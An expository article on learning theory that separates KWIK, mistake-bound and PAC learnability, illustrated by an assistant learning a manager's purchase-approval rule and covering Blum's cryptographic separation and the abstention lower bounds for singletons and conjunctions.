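# Separations between KWIK, mistake-bound and PAC learnability

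## Three standards for a learner: PAC, mistake bounds and KWIK

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how much experience a learner needs before it can predict well, and there are different standards one can choose for predicting well. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning aims for a low error rate on typical cases. Mistake-bound learning allows only a handful of mistakes in total, whatever cases come up. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is the strictest of the three. A KWIK learner must never give a wrong answer, and it says "I don't know" when it is unsure, but it must not do so too often.

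Banning wrong answers can make learning much harder. Some rules can be learned with a single mistake, but a learner that is allowed no mistakes has to say "I don't know" exponentially many times to learn them.

### The assistant and the manager

Suppose a new assistant has to learn which purchase requests her manager approves. Each request comes on a form with three yes/no boxes: cheap (under 500 dollars, say), planned (in this year's budget) and urgent. A completed form is an *input*, and X is the set of all possible inputs. Three boxes give 2³ = 8 inputs, and twenty boxes would give over a million. The manager's decision to approve or refuse is the *label*.

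The manager decides every form by a fixed rule, called the *target* and written h*. The assistant doesn't know this rule, but she has a list of candidates. For example, he might approve whatever is cheap, or only what is both cheap and planned. Her list is the *hypothesis class* H, and |H| is the number of rules on it. If the target is on the list, the problem is *realizable*.

Realizability is a strong assumption, and a guarantee of never being wrong depends entirely on it. An assistant who has ruled out every candidate rule but one will trust the one that remains, and if the manager's real rule was never on her list, she will be confidently wrong. The definitions below all assume realizability.

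### Random inputs: PAC learning

In the PAC model, each form is drawn independently from a probability distribution D over X that the assistant doesn't know. She first observes m forms, each labeled with the manager's decision. She then chooses a rule h and uses it to handle all later requests, without receiving any more labels. The error of h is the probability that h and h* differ on a new form drawn from D.

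Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, call H *PAC learnable* if there is an algorithm and a function m_H(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every target that makes the problem realizable, m_H(ε, δ) random examples are enough for the algorithm to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε. The theory therefore bounds the number of examples. The δ allows for bad luck (all the forms she saw might have been copies of the same one), and the ε allows for rare kinds of form that her sample missed.

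For a finite class H, that number is modest. The chance that a rule with error above ε matches the manager on all of m random forms is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). At most |H| rules are this bad, so the chance that at least one of them matches him on all m forms is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This bound drops to δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With a thousand candidate rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the assistant needs 231 past decisions, after which she may follow any rule on her list that fits them all.

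The PAC model goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which differs from the textbook definition in several ways. Valiant's learner received random examples that were all positive (approved forms, in the assistant's case). It could also ask an oracle whether a given input was positive, and Valiant thought the oracle might in practice be a human expert. The learned rule could refuse an input that the target approves, but never approve one that the target refuses. A single parameter served as both ε and δ. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The textbook definition does not require this, so a class can be PAC learnable under it even if no known algorithm learns the class in polynomial time.

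A PAC guarantee has two limits. The assistant can keep misjudging the same rare form forever, as long as such forms make up no more than a fraction ε of the traffic. The guarantee also covers only traffic drawn from D, so it no longer holds if her colleagues notice what gets through and start to write their requests differently.

### Arbitrary inputs: mistake bounds

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a model with no training period and no distribution. He noted that Barzdin and Freivald had discussed essentially the same model in 1972. In each trial, a form arrives, the assistant predicts "approve" or "refuse", and then she finds out whether she was right. Because there are only two possible labels, this is the same as seeing the label.

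An adversary may choose the forms and their order. This is a worst-case assumption, so no one in the office needs to be trying to trick her. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible sequence holds for every sequence, including those in which people adapt their requests to her earlier answers.

This model measures a learner by its total number of wrong predictions, and no single one counts as failure. For a learning algorithm A, let M_A(H) be the largest number of wrong predictions that A makes, over all targets in H and all sequences of inputs, of any length. Any finite number at or above M_A(H) is a *mistake bound* for A. The bound limits how many mistakes A makes but not when it makes them. The adversary can send the same form for ten years before sending a new one, so a long run without mistakes doesn't show that the assistant has finished learning.

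### No wrong answers: KWIK

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, kept the arbitrary inputs but allowed no mistakes. Their work was motivated by reinforcement learning, where a program's actions affect which inputs it receives next. Their definition, which follows, allows outputs to be numbers as well as yes/no labels.

The learner and the environment (whatever produces the inputs) both know H and two parameters, ε and δ. The environment picks a target h* from H. In each round, it picks an input x, and the learner either outputs a prediction ŷ or abstains by outputting ⊥. A prediction must satisfy |ŷ − h*(x)| ≤ ε. One prediction that violates this makes the entire run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. After an abstention, and only then, the learner observes the correct output or a noisy version of it. The number of abstentions over the whole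 run, however long, must stay within a bound B(ε, δ), which ideally grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

KWIK learning uses the same symbols as PAC learning, but ε has a different meaning. In PAC learning it limits the share of inputs on which the learner may be wrong, while in KWIK learning it limits the error of every answer the learner gives. The simplest noisy example in Li and colleagues' paper is a biased coin, where the task is to state the probability of heads. Each time the learner abstains, it sees a flip, and it averages the flips to form its estimate. After (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ) flips, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner never has to abstain again. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this takes 1,060 abstentions.

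With two labels and no noise, the definition needs neither ε nor δ. If the labels are 0 and 1, a predicted label within ε of the true one is exactly right for any ε below 1. Without noise, there is no need to allow for unlucky label flips, so δ can be zero. The learner must then make only correct predictions and abstain at most B times, whatever the target and inputs. The smallest B that a learner can achieve for a class is that class's *KWIK number*.

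### What the assistant can be sure of

The rules on the assistant's list that agree with every label so far make up the *version space* V, a term Littlestone took from Mitchell's 1982 work. V starts as the whole of H and shrinks with every informative label. Under realizability, it always contains the target.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, define the *disagreement region* of V, or DIS(V), as the set of inputs that at least one rule in V labels positive and at least one other labels negative. For the assistant, these are the forms on which her surviving candidate rules disagree.

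Li and colleagues give two very general noise-free methods. The cruder one is *memorization*. The assistant records the answer for each form she asks about, repeats it when the form returns, and abstains on any new form. She never abstains twice on the same form, so she abstains at most |X| times. This works for any class, but only because she learns nothing about one form from another.

The other method is *enumeration*. When a form comes in, the assistant works out how each rule in V would label it. If all the rules give the same label, she predicts that label. Otherwise, she abstains, sees the manager's decision, and removes from V every rule that gave the wrong label. Each abstention removes at least one rule, because the rules disagreed, but never the target, so she abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

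This run has four candidate rules for what the manager approves: "cheap", "cheap and planned", "cheap or urgent", and "planned". His actual rule is "cheap and planned". A dash marks a rule the assistant has already eliminated.

| Request | Cheap | Cheap and planned | Cheap or urgent | Planned | Assistant | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheap, planned, not urgent | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
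| 2. Costly, unplanned, urgent | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse | ⊥ | refuse |
| 3. Costly, planned, not urgent | refuse | refuse | – | approve | ⊥ | refuse |
| 4. Costly, planned, urgent | refuse | refuse | – | – | refuse | refuse |
| 5. Cheap, unplanned, not urgent | approve | refuse | – | – | ⊥ | refuse |

The assistant gets request 1 right without knowing the rule, because every rule on her list allows it. If request 4 had come first, the rules on her list would have split two against two. But two earlier refusals have already settled the answer, so she can give it even though she has never seen that form. The disagreement region starts with five of the eight possible forms and shrinks to four, then two, then none.

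She abstains three times, which is |H| − 1, so the bound is tight for this class. The number of abstentions also depends on the order of the requests. If request 4 had come first, she would have abstained only twice, because the refusal would have eliminated two rules at once and request 5 would have eliminated another, leaving one rule.

Enumeration's advantage over memorization depends on how few hypotheses there are compared with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with n patrons, one of whom, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The task is to predict from who is in the bar whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible gatherings to memorize, but only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times. However, Balsubramani (2015), in the survey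 *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, points out that storing the whole version space can take exponential memory.

### Why there is no bolder way to be safe

No method can abstain less than enumeration and be just as safe. Suppose a form x lies in the disagreement region. Then V contains a rule h₁ that approves x and a rule h₂ that refuses it. Both fit every label so far, so the assistant's records would be the same whichever of the two the manager follows. If the assistant predicts "approve", she is wrong if the target is h₂, and if she predicts "refuse", she is wrong if it is h₁. A learner that has to be right for every target in H must therefore abstain on x. This is why the optimal algorithm of Zhang and Chaudhuri, which takes a budget of permitted mistakes, always abstains when rules in V disagree and the budget is zero.

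If x lies outside the region, every hypothesis in V gives x the same label, and that label is correct because the target is in V. The assistant could still abstain, but she would be asking for a label she already had.

So a noise-free KWIK learner that never abstains unnecessarily abstains exactly on the disagreement region, and its number of abstentions depends only on the inputs and the target. The KWIK number of a class H is the length of the longest sequence of inputs, labeled by some target in H, in which each input is in the disagreement region when it arrives. Enumeration also never abstains more often than memorization, because once an input has been labeled, every hypothesis in V agrees on it, so enumeration can't abstain on it again either.

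The same reasoning resolves a discrepancy between papers. Li and colleagues show the learner a label only after an abstention, while Zhang and Chaudhuri reveal one after every round. Balsubramani remarks that the second protocol is still consistent with KWIK, because a KWIK learner makes no mistakes. If the assistant predicts with confidence and the manager then announces his decision, every rule in V already implied that decision, so she has no rules to eliminate. With noise this would no longer hold, because each additional coin flip improves the estimate whether or not the learner asked for it.

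### From abstentions to mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, treat mistake-bound learning and KWIK learning as the two ends of one trade-off. The learner may not abstain in the mistake-bound model and may not make mistakes in KWIK. A KWIK learner is easy to convert into a mistake-bound learner.

A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses whenever it would have said "I don't know". The KWIK guarantee ensures that its other predictions are correct, so it can be wrong only on a guess. The mistake-bound protocol reveals the right label after every round, so a guess gives the learner the same information as an abstention did, and the rest of its method is unchanged. As Balsubramani states, any KWIK algorithm with at most B abstentions therefore converts into a mistake-bound algorithm with at most B mistakes. Applied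 to enumeration, this change gives the algorithm that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call Consistent, which always predicts with some rule that fits the labels so far. Its mistake bound is |H| − 1, the same as enumeration's bound on abstentions.

That number can greatly overstate how many mistakes a guesser would make, because guesses are sometimes right. In the run above, an assistant who guessed "refuse" at each of her three abstentions would have made no mistakes. Always guessing "refuse" won't work this well for every target, but she can guess with the majority of the surviving rules. Each mistake then removes at least half of them, so with four candidates she makes at most two mistakes, compared with three abstentions when she answered only if certain.

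Littlestone observed that one can also adapt a mistake-bounded algorithm to Valiant's random setting, so a class with a mistake bound is PAC learnable. A class with a finite KWIK number has a mistake bound no larger than that number, so KWIK is the strictest of the three standards and PAC the weakest. The size of the gaps between them depends on the class. For the four rules on the assistant's list, the mistake bound is two and the KWIK number is three. For rules that require several features to be present at once, Li and colleagues already knew in 2008 that the gap between these two numbers is exponential in the number of features.

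## Where PAC learning and mistake bounds come apart

If the assistant's method makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of forms, she can turn it into a PAC learner. Her only difficulty is knowing when to stop. If the forms are drawn at random from a fixed distribution D, she can stop after a long run of correct predictions, because it is evidence that her current rule is good. It would not be evidence if an adversary chose the forms.

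### From a mistake bound to PAC learning

She should change her rule only after a mistake. If her method also adjusts itself after correct predictions, she can make it skip those rounds. The Oxford lecture notes *Online Learning, Mistake Bounds, Perceptron Algorithm* show that the bound of M mistakes still holds, because the method then behaves as if it had seen only the forms it got wrong, and it can't get more than M forms wrong on any sequence.

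The learner draws random examples and keeps its current rule until the rule has been right k times in a row, where k is (1/ε) ln((M + 1)/δ), rounded up. If the rule makes a mistake before then, the learner updates it and restarts the count. The learner makes at most M mistakes, so it uses at most M + 1 rules and stops within (M + 1)k examples.

She is unlikely to stop on a rule with error above ε. As in the calculation for finite classes, such a rule gets k fresh random examples right with probability at most e^(−εk), which is at most δ/(M + 1) by the choice of k. She tests at most M + 1 rules, so the probability that she stops on one with error above ε is at most δ, which is the PAC guarantee.

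If M = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, then ln(21/0.05) is about 6.04, so a rule has to be correct on 121 examples in a row before the learner accepts it. The learner needs at most 21 × 121 = 2,541 examples in all.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning*, found that this method, which dates from 1987, usually stops well before reaching that total. A rule with error above 5% fails after fewer than 20 examples on average. A rule accurate enough to last much longer has a fair chance of classifying all 121 correctly, which ends the process. They proved that a constant times M/ε examples are enough, provided δ is no smaller than some fixed power of 1/M. Littlestone had found a method in 1989 that needs about as few examples for every δ, but it keeps up to M old rules in memory and compares them all on fresh examples at the end.

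No such conversion from PAC learning to mistake bounds works in general. A measure of how hard a class is to learn under each standard helps explain why.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules produce every possible labeling of that set. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The assistant's four candidate rules ("cheap", "cheap and planned", "cheap or urgent", "planned") shatter the pair made up of the costly, planned, urgent form and the cheap, unplanned, non-urgent form, because each rule gives the pair a different one of the four possible labelings. Shattering three forms would take eight rules, so the VC dimension is 2.

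Learning a class of VC dimension d to error ε takes at least on the order of d/ε random examples. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard distribution that shows this. It puts probability 1 − 8ε on one form in a shattered set and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1. Those forms turn up rarely, and because every labeling is possible, the label of one gives no information about the others. To get her error down to ε, the assistant must have seen most of them. A finite VC dimension is also sufficient for PAC learning, even when the class is infinite.

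For mistake bounds, the corresponding measure comes from the adversary's best plan, which Zhang and Chaudhuri describe as a *mistake tree*. Each branching point is an input, with one branch for each label. Each leaf is a rule in H that agrees with all the labels on the path to it, and all paths have the same length. The adversary sends the input at the top, waits for the assistant's prediction, declares it wrong, and moves down the branch with the opposite label. If the tree has depth d, she makes d mistakes, and the rule at the leaf fits every label she received, so the adversary has kept its promise about the target.

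The *Littlestone dimension* of H, or Ldim(H), is the greatest depth of any mistake tree for H. For a finite class, one can compute it by recursion. A version space V with a single rule has dimension 0. Otherwise, write V⁺ and V⁻ for the rules in V that label an input x positive and negative. Then

Ldim(V) = 1 + max over x in DIS(V) of min(Ldim(V⁺), Ldim(V⁻)).

We take the maximum because the adversary picks the input, and the minimum because the assistant's prediction determines which branch the adversary has to take. The assistant will leave whichever branch is worse for the adversary.

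The recursion also gives her an optimal strategy, which Littlestone called the standard optimal algorithm. She computes Ldim(V⁺) and Ldim(V⁻) and predicts the label with the larger value. If she is wrong, the remaining rules are those with the smaller value, which is at most Ldim(V) − 1, so she makes at most Ldim(H) mistakes in total. The mistake tree shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

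A shattered set of d inputs always yields a mistake tree of depth d, in which each level repeats a different input from the set. The Littlestone dimension is therefore at least the VC dimension. It can be larger because the next input in a mistake tree may depend on earlier labels, while a shattered set is fixed in advance.

Suppose the assistant guesses with the majority of her surviving rules, a strategy called the *halving algorithm*. After m mistakes, at most |H|/2^m rules remain. The target is always one of them, so m can't exceed log₂|H|. With a thousand candidate rules, she makes at most nine mistakes.

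### A spending limit

Now suppose the manager approves every request up to some price and refuses everything above it. If prices are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the candidate rules are the thresholds on the unit interval. There are infinitely many, so log₂|H| gives no bound.

The VC dimension of this class is 1. Depending on his limit, the manager may approve or refuse any given price strictly between 0 and 1, so the class shatters single prices. It can't shatter two prices, because no limit makes him refuse the lower price and approve the higher one.

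PAC learning is easy here. The assistant looks at m random past decisions and sets her limit at the highest price she has seen him approve. She then errs only on prices between her limit and his. Her error is at most ε if any of her examples falls in the stretch of prices just below his limit that has probability ε. The chance that none does is at most (1 − ε)^m, so (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough to keep that chance at or below δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 60 examples.

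The same problem has no mistake bound when an adversary chooses the requests. The adversary sends a request priced at 0.5 and gives whichever answer she didn't predict. "Refuse" means the limit is below 0.5, and "approve" means it is at least 0.5. Either way, she has made a mistake, and the possible limits still fill an interval half as long as before. The adversary then repeats this with a request priced at the midpoint of that interval. It can force any finite number of mistakes this way, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

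The assistant's uncertainty shrinks as fast in this game as in a well-run binary search, but that doesn't help her, because the adversary always picks requests from the interval where she is still uncertain. Random requests rarely fall in that interval once it is small.

If there are only N possible limits, the adversary can bisect them only finitely many times. Halving makes at most ⌊log₂ N⌋ mistakes (log₂ N rounded down). The adversary can force any learner to make that many, because it can keep at least half of the remaining limits, rounded down, possible after each mistake. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000, the best learner makes at most nine mistakes, while a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain 999 times.

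Every class without a finite mistake bound contains threshold problems of every size, so thresholds are not an isolated case. This follows because every class of Littlestone dimension at least d contains a copy of the thresholds on about log d points, a fact that *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (Bun, 2020) relies on.

### With n-bit inputs, the gap in counts is small

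The gap between the two measures can be infinite only if there are infinitely many possible inputs. If each input consists of n yes/no values, there are only 2^n possible inputs, which limits the gap.

A class of VC dimension d ≥ 1 can't contain very many rules on 2^n inputs. By a combinatorial result known as Sauer's lemma, |H| is at most (e·2^n/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. Taking logarithms, halving makes at most

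d(n + log₂ e − log₂ d) ≤ d(n + 1.45)

mistakes. For d = 1 and n = 20, that is 21 mistakes. Thresholds with 2^20 possible cut-offs need exactly 20, so the bound is nearly tight there.

So if the number of random examples a class needs grows only polynomially with n, its optimal mistake bound does too. Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, starts from this equivalence and points out that it doesn't account for computing time. Halving has to evaluate every surviving rule before each prediction. A class of VC dimension 10 on 20-bit forms has a mistake bound of at most 214, but the same formula allows it up to about 10^54 rules.

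### Blum's separation in computing time

Blum asked whether PAC and mistake-bound learnability remain equivalent for learners that run in polynomial time. A PAC learner must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the target's description. A mistake-bound learner must make each prediction in polynomial time, and its total number of mistakes must be polynomial in n and the length of the target's description. Either learner may predict with any efficient procedure, even one that doesn't correspond to a rule in H.

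His answer is no, if one-way functions exist. A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but every polynomial-time algorithm fails to invert it on all but a negligible share of random inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The assumption is equivalent to the existence of *pseudorandom generators*, and Blum builds his class from one. His generator G turns k random bits into 2k bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish from truly random ones. His proof also needs G to be secure against attacks that use a different polynomial-size circuit for each input length, although he notes that a less tidy version of the argument avoids this.

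The construction starts with a secret k-bit string s, called the seed, where k is roughly √n. Applying G to s and splitting the result in half gives a left string and a right string, each k bits long. Repeating this on each new string, for k levels in total, produces a binary tree with a string at every node and 2^k leaves, numbered from left to right starting at 0. The label of a leaf is the last bit of its string.

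Each leaf i has an input x_i, which consists of the number i and, for each left turn on the path from the top of the tree to leaf i, the string at the right child of the node where the path turns. For k = 4, leaf 5 is 0101 in binary, so its path goes left, right, left, right. The input x₅ therefore contains the string at the top of the right half of the tree, above leaves 8 to 15, and the string just above leaves 6 and 7. Anyone can run G downward from these two strings to compute the label of every leaf from 6 to 15. But x₅ contains no string on the path to leaf 5, and nothing from which to compute the labels of leaves 0 to 4.

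Each seed defines one target, which labels x_i positive if leaf i has label 1 and labels every other input negative, including inputs that don't have the right form for any leaf.

A PAC learner handles this class almost exactly as the assistant handled the spending limit. It draws (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random examples and keeps the positive one with the lowest leaf number, i. If it has seen no positive example, it always predicts negative. For a new input numbered j > i, it computes from x_i what x_j and its label should be. If the input matches x_j, it predicts that label, and otherwise it predicts negative. It also predicts negative for any input numbered below i. It can be wrong only on positive inputs numbered below i, and the chance that these have total probability above ε is at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, this again takes 60 examples.

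The learner needs to be able to jump from one leaf to a later one, because the leaves in a random sample may be exponentially far apart and computing every step between them would take too long. In Blum's tree, getting from x_i to any later x_j takes at most on the order of k² uses of G.

The adversary sends the same inputs in reverse order, starting from the last leaf. When x_t arrives, the learner has seen the labels of all the leaves after t, but it could have computed them all from x_t. Those labels therefore don't help it predict the label of x_t, which it can't compute from x_t alone. The learner can do no better than guess, so it is wrong about half the time.

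Suppose a polynomial-time learner made at most P(n) mistakes. It would be wrong on at most a quarter of the first 4P(n) inputs, so at some position t it would be right with probability at least 3/4 over a random choice of seed. Anyone holding x_t alone could compute all the later inputs and labels, feed them to the learner in reverse, and get its prediction for x_t. To show that such a predictor would break the generator G, Blum replaces the strings in x_t with random ones, a piece at a time. By the end the predictor can have no advantage over guessing, so its accuracy must drop noticeably at some step, where it distinguishes G's output from random bits.

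For n = 10,000, k is about 100, so there are at most about 2^100 targets. Halving would make at most 100 mistakes, but it would have to check around 10^30 seeds. The class can therefore be learned with few mistakes if computation is unlimited, and it can be learned quickly from random examples, but no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a polynomial number of mistakes. A polynomial-time KWIK learner is also impossible, because making it guess whenever it would abstain would yield a polynomial-time mistake-bound learner.

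The hardness holds for nearly every seed. It also holds when the learner can make *membership queries*, in which it chooses an input and asks for its label. To learn anything useful from a query, the learner would have to produce a valid x_i from further left in the tree, and doing that would break the generator.

### How much the separation depends on the setting

Bun showed that Blum's class stays hard to learn efficiently even if mistakes only have to become rare, rather than stay under a fixed limit. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner for the class can keep its expected mistakes over T rounds below a polynomial in n times T^(1−η), for any fixed η > 0. Bun also gave the class an efficient PAC learner that is differentially private, meaning that its output depends very little on any single example. This was somewhat surprising, because a class is privately PAC learnable from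 finitely many examples exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is also when it has a finite mistake bound. The two kinds of learnability are therefore equivalent if running time is ignored, but there is no efficient way to convert one kind of learner into the other.

For other classes, limiting the adversary's computing power can greatly reduce the number of mistakes it can force. Blanc and colleagues pick a random set containing about half of all n-bit inputs and consider the class of all rules that label every input outside the set negative. An adversary with unlimited computing power can force at least 2^n/2 mistakes. But an adversary that is a circuit of size s can find only a limited number of inputs in the set, so a learner that predicts "negative" unless it remembers the input as positive makes at most on the order of s log s mistakes. Limiting the adversary to polynomial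 time doesn't help the learner with Blum's class, because an adversary that knows the seed only has to count down and run G, which takes polynomial time.

In *transductive* online learning, the learner sees all the inputs before it has to label the first one. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) places this setting between PAC and ordinary online learning, and cites a general method by Kakade and Kalai for converting efficient batch learners into transductive online learners, with excess mistakes growing as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Blum's reversed sequence is no longer hard in this setting, because the learner can compute the label of every other input from the last one, which has the lowest leaf number.

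Blum asked whether a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions would suffice to separate PAC learning from mistake-bound learning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) assumes only that RP ≠ NP, which means roughly that randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. It shows that, under this assumption, there is a class for which no efficient algorithm achieves the optimal mistake bound. This result separates fast mistake-bound learners from slow ones, but it doesn't separate PAC learning from mistake-bound learning.

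Blum's other open question was whether any natural class shows the separation. He called his own class "very non-natural", and in 1994 every natural class with a known polynomial-time PAC algorithm also had a mistake-bound one. The mistake-bound algorithm was sometimes harder to find, and for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules, it came later. Researchers who need a separation of this kind still use Blum's construction. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) uses it to study learners that should give the same output on two different samples. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis modify it in *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) to get a class that is hard to learn online. Given only random positive examples of a concept in this class, an efficient program can still learn to generate new ones almost uniformly.

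## Singletons and conjunctions: few mistakes, exponentially many abstentions

Singletons and conjunctions, two of the simplest classes, separate mistake-bound learning from KWIK without any unproved assumption. The proofs only count abstentions, so they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Blum needed an unproved assumption and a specially built class to separate PAC learning from mistake-bound learning on n-bit inputs.

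### One approved form

Suppose the manager approves exactly one of the 2^n possible forms. The candidate rules are then the *singletons*, one for each form, so |H| = 2^n.

An assistant who may make mistakes can answer "refuse" every time until she is wrong. Only the approved form can prove her wrong, and once it has, she knows the rule, so she makes at most one mistake. No assistant can guarantee making none, because the manager could approve or refuse any first form.

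Now suppose the assistant must never be wrong. The adversary sends the forms one at a time, in any order and without repeats, and the manager refuses each one. When a form x arrives with at least one other still to come, the rule that approves only x fits every label so far, and so does a rule that approves only one later form. These rules disagree on x, so x is in the disagreement region and the assistant has to abstain. The manager's refusal then eliminates only the rule that approves x, so the assistant abstains on 2^n − 1 forms before a single rule remains.

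Enumeration abstains at most |H| − 1 times, which matches the lower bound, so the KWIK number of the singletons is exactly 2^n − 1. With three boxes on the form that is 7, and with twenty it is 1,048,575. If a hundred new forms arrived each day, 250 days a year, the assistant would ask about every one of them for almost 42 years. Sayedi and colleagues use this class to show that a problem can be easy in the mistake-bound model but hard under KWIK, and they note that allowing a single mistake reduces the abstentions to zero.

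The order of the forms makes no difference here. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, used much the same adversary against a learner that chooses which inputs to ask about, and that learner also needs 2^n − 1 questions in the worst case. Her adversary answers "no" to every question, and each answer rules out at most one remaining input.

Her learner could also propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample if the rule was wrong. This doesn't help if every proposal has to be a singleton, because each failed proposal rules out only itself. But if the learner may propose "refuse everything", the only possible counterexample is the approved form, which identifies the target. The assistant who makes one mistake benefits from the same freedom. She knows "refuse everything" is false because it isn't on her list, but she can still use it because it is wrong on only one form.

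### Learning a list of requirements with few mistakes

A manager is more likely to have a list of requirements and to approve a form only if it meets them all. If each requirement is that a certain box is ticked, his rule is a *monotone conjunction*. "Cheap" and "cheap and planned" are examples. With n boxes there are 2^n monotone conjunctions, because he may or may not require each box. These include the rule that requires nothing, which approves every form, and the rule that requires every box, which approves only a form with all of them ticked.

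The mistake-bound learner for this class starts with all n boxes on its list of possible requirements. It predicts "approve" if every box on the list is ticked and "refuse" otherwise. When the learner predicts "refuse" but the manager approves the form, it crosses off every box left blank on that form, since he evidently doesn't require them.

Suppose the form has three boxes, "cheap", "urgent" and "planned", and the manager only cares whether a purchase is planned. The first form is cheap and planned but not urgent. The assistant predicts "refuse", he approves it, and she crosses off "urgent". The next form is planned but neither cheap nor urgent. She is wrong again and crosses off "cheap", so she has his exact rule after two mistakes.

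She never crosses off a real requirement, so any form with every box on her list ticked also satisfies the manager, and her approvals are always right. She can only err by refusing a form he approves. Each time she does, she crosses at least one box off her list, so she makes at most n mistakes.

No learner can guarantee fewer than n mistakes. The adversary can send the n forms that have exactly one blank box. The manager approves such a form exactly when he doesn't require the blank box, so each form's label is independent of the others. The adversary can therefore contradict all n of the learner's predictions, and some monotone conjunction will still fit the labels.

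If the manager can also require a box to be blank ("not urgent"), the learner starts with 2n possible requirements, two for each box. No form can be both urgent and not urgent, so the learner at first refuses every form. The first approved form violates exactly one requirement in each pair, so the learner drops n of them. Every later mistake removes at least one of the remaining n. The learner therefore makes at most n + 1 mistakes, the figure Li and colleagues give for conjunctions.

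Angluin traces this method of elimination to Valiant and applies it to rules whose requirements are themselves alternatives, such as "cheap or planned". If each requirement offers at most k alternatives, the list starts with at most (2n + 1)^k requirements, and each mistake removes at least one. She explains that the method works so well because its predictions match a majority vote over all the rules that its past mistakes haven't ruled out, with ties going to "refuse". With twenty boxes, the assistant can match a vote over up to a million rules by keeping a list of at most twenty items.

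### The same requirements without a single mistake

Suppose the manager requires every box to be ticked. The adversary sends the KWIK learner every form except the fully ticked one, from fewest ticks to most, and the manager refuses them all.

The assistant has to abstain on each of these forms. When a form x arrives, consider the rule that requires exactly the boxes ticked on x. It approves x but refuses every earlier form, because no other form with as few ticks as x has all of x's ticks. This rule therefore fits every label so far. The manager's own rule also fits them, but it refuses x, so x is in the disagreement region.

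There are 2^n − 1 incomplete forms, so the assistant abstains 2^n − 1 times. This again equals |H| − 1, the most abstentions that enumeration can require, so the KWIK number of the monotone conjunctions is 2^n − 1.

With three boxes, the run is seven forms long. In this table, C, P and U stand for cheap, planned and urgent, and a rule such as CP requires both C and P. Each form's three digits give its values of C, P and U.

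| Form | Boxes ticked | Rule eliminated by the refusal | Version space afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | no requirements | C, P, U, CP, CU, PU, CPU |
| 100 | C | C | P, U, CP, CU, PU, CPU |
| 010 | P | P | U, CP, CU, PU, CPU |
| 001 | U | U | CP, CU, PU, CPU |
| 110 | C, P | CP | CU, PU, CPU |
| 101 | C, U | CU | PU, CPU |
| 011 | P, U | PU | CPU |

After the seventh refusal, the assistant knows that the manager will approve form 111, although she has never seen him approve anything.

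With twenty boxes, the same procedure forces 1,048,575 abstentions, while the learner with the list makes at most 20 mistakes on any sequence. It makes none on this sequence, because it starts by assuming that the manager requires every box, which is true here, and so it correctly predicts "refuse" every time. The KWIK learner could make the same predictions, but nothing it has observed guarantees that they are right.

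Li and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a KWIK learner may need Ω(2^(n/2)) abstentions for conjunctions, meaning at least some constant times 2^(n/2). Their extended version of 2011 gives a stronger lower bound of Ω(2^n) and cites Lihong Li's doctoral thesis, *A unifying framework for computational reinforcement learning theory* (2009), for the sequence of inputs. For n = 20, 2^(n/2) is 1,024 and 2^n is 1,048,576.

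The weaker bound also follows from the singletons. Divide the n boxes into n/2 pairs, and consider only rules that require exactly one box from each pair and forms with exactly one box ticked in each pair. Each of these forms satisfies exactly one of these rules. The monotone conjunctions therefore contain a copy of the singletons on 2^(n/2) forms, which forces 2^(n/2) − 1 abstentions.

Allowing the manager to require blank boxes makes things slightly worse. A rule that fixes the value of every box approves exactly one form, so the class now contains all 2^n singletons. The adversary can have the manager refuse every form except two, x and y, that differ in a single box. He may then approve x only, y only, or both. The assistant has to ask about y, and if he approves it, she has to ask about x too. She therefore abstains on all 2^n forms, which is no better than memorization. Enumeration's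 general guarantee is much looser here. Each box can be required ticked, required blank or irrelevant, so there are 3^n rules, or about 3.5 billion for twenty boxes.

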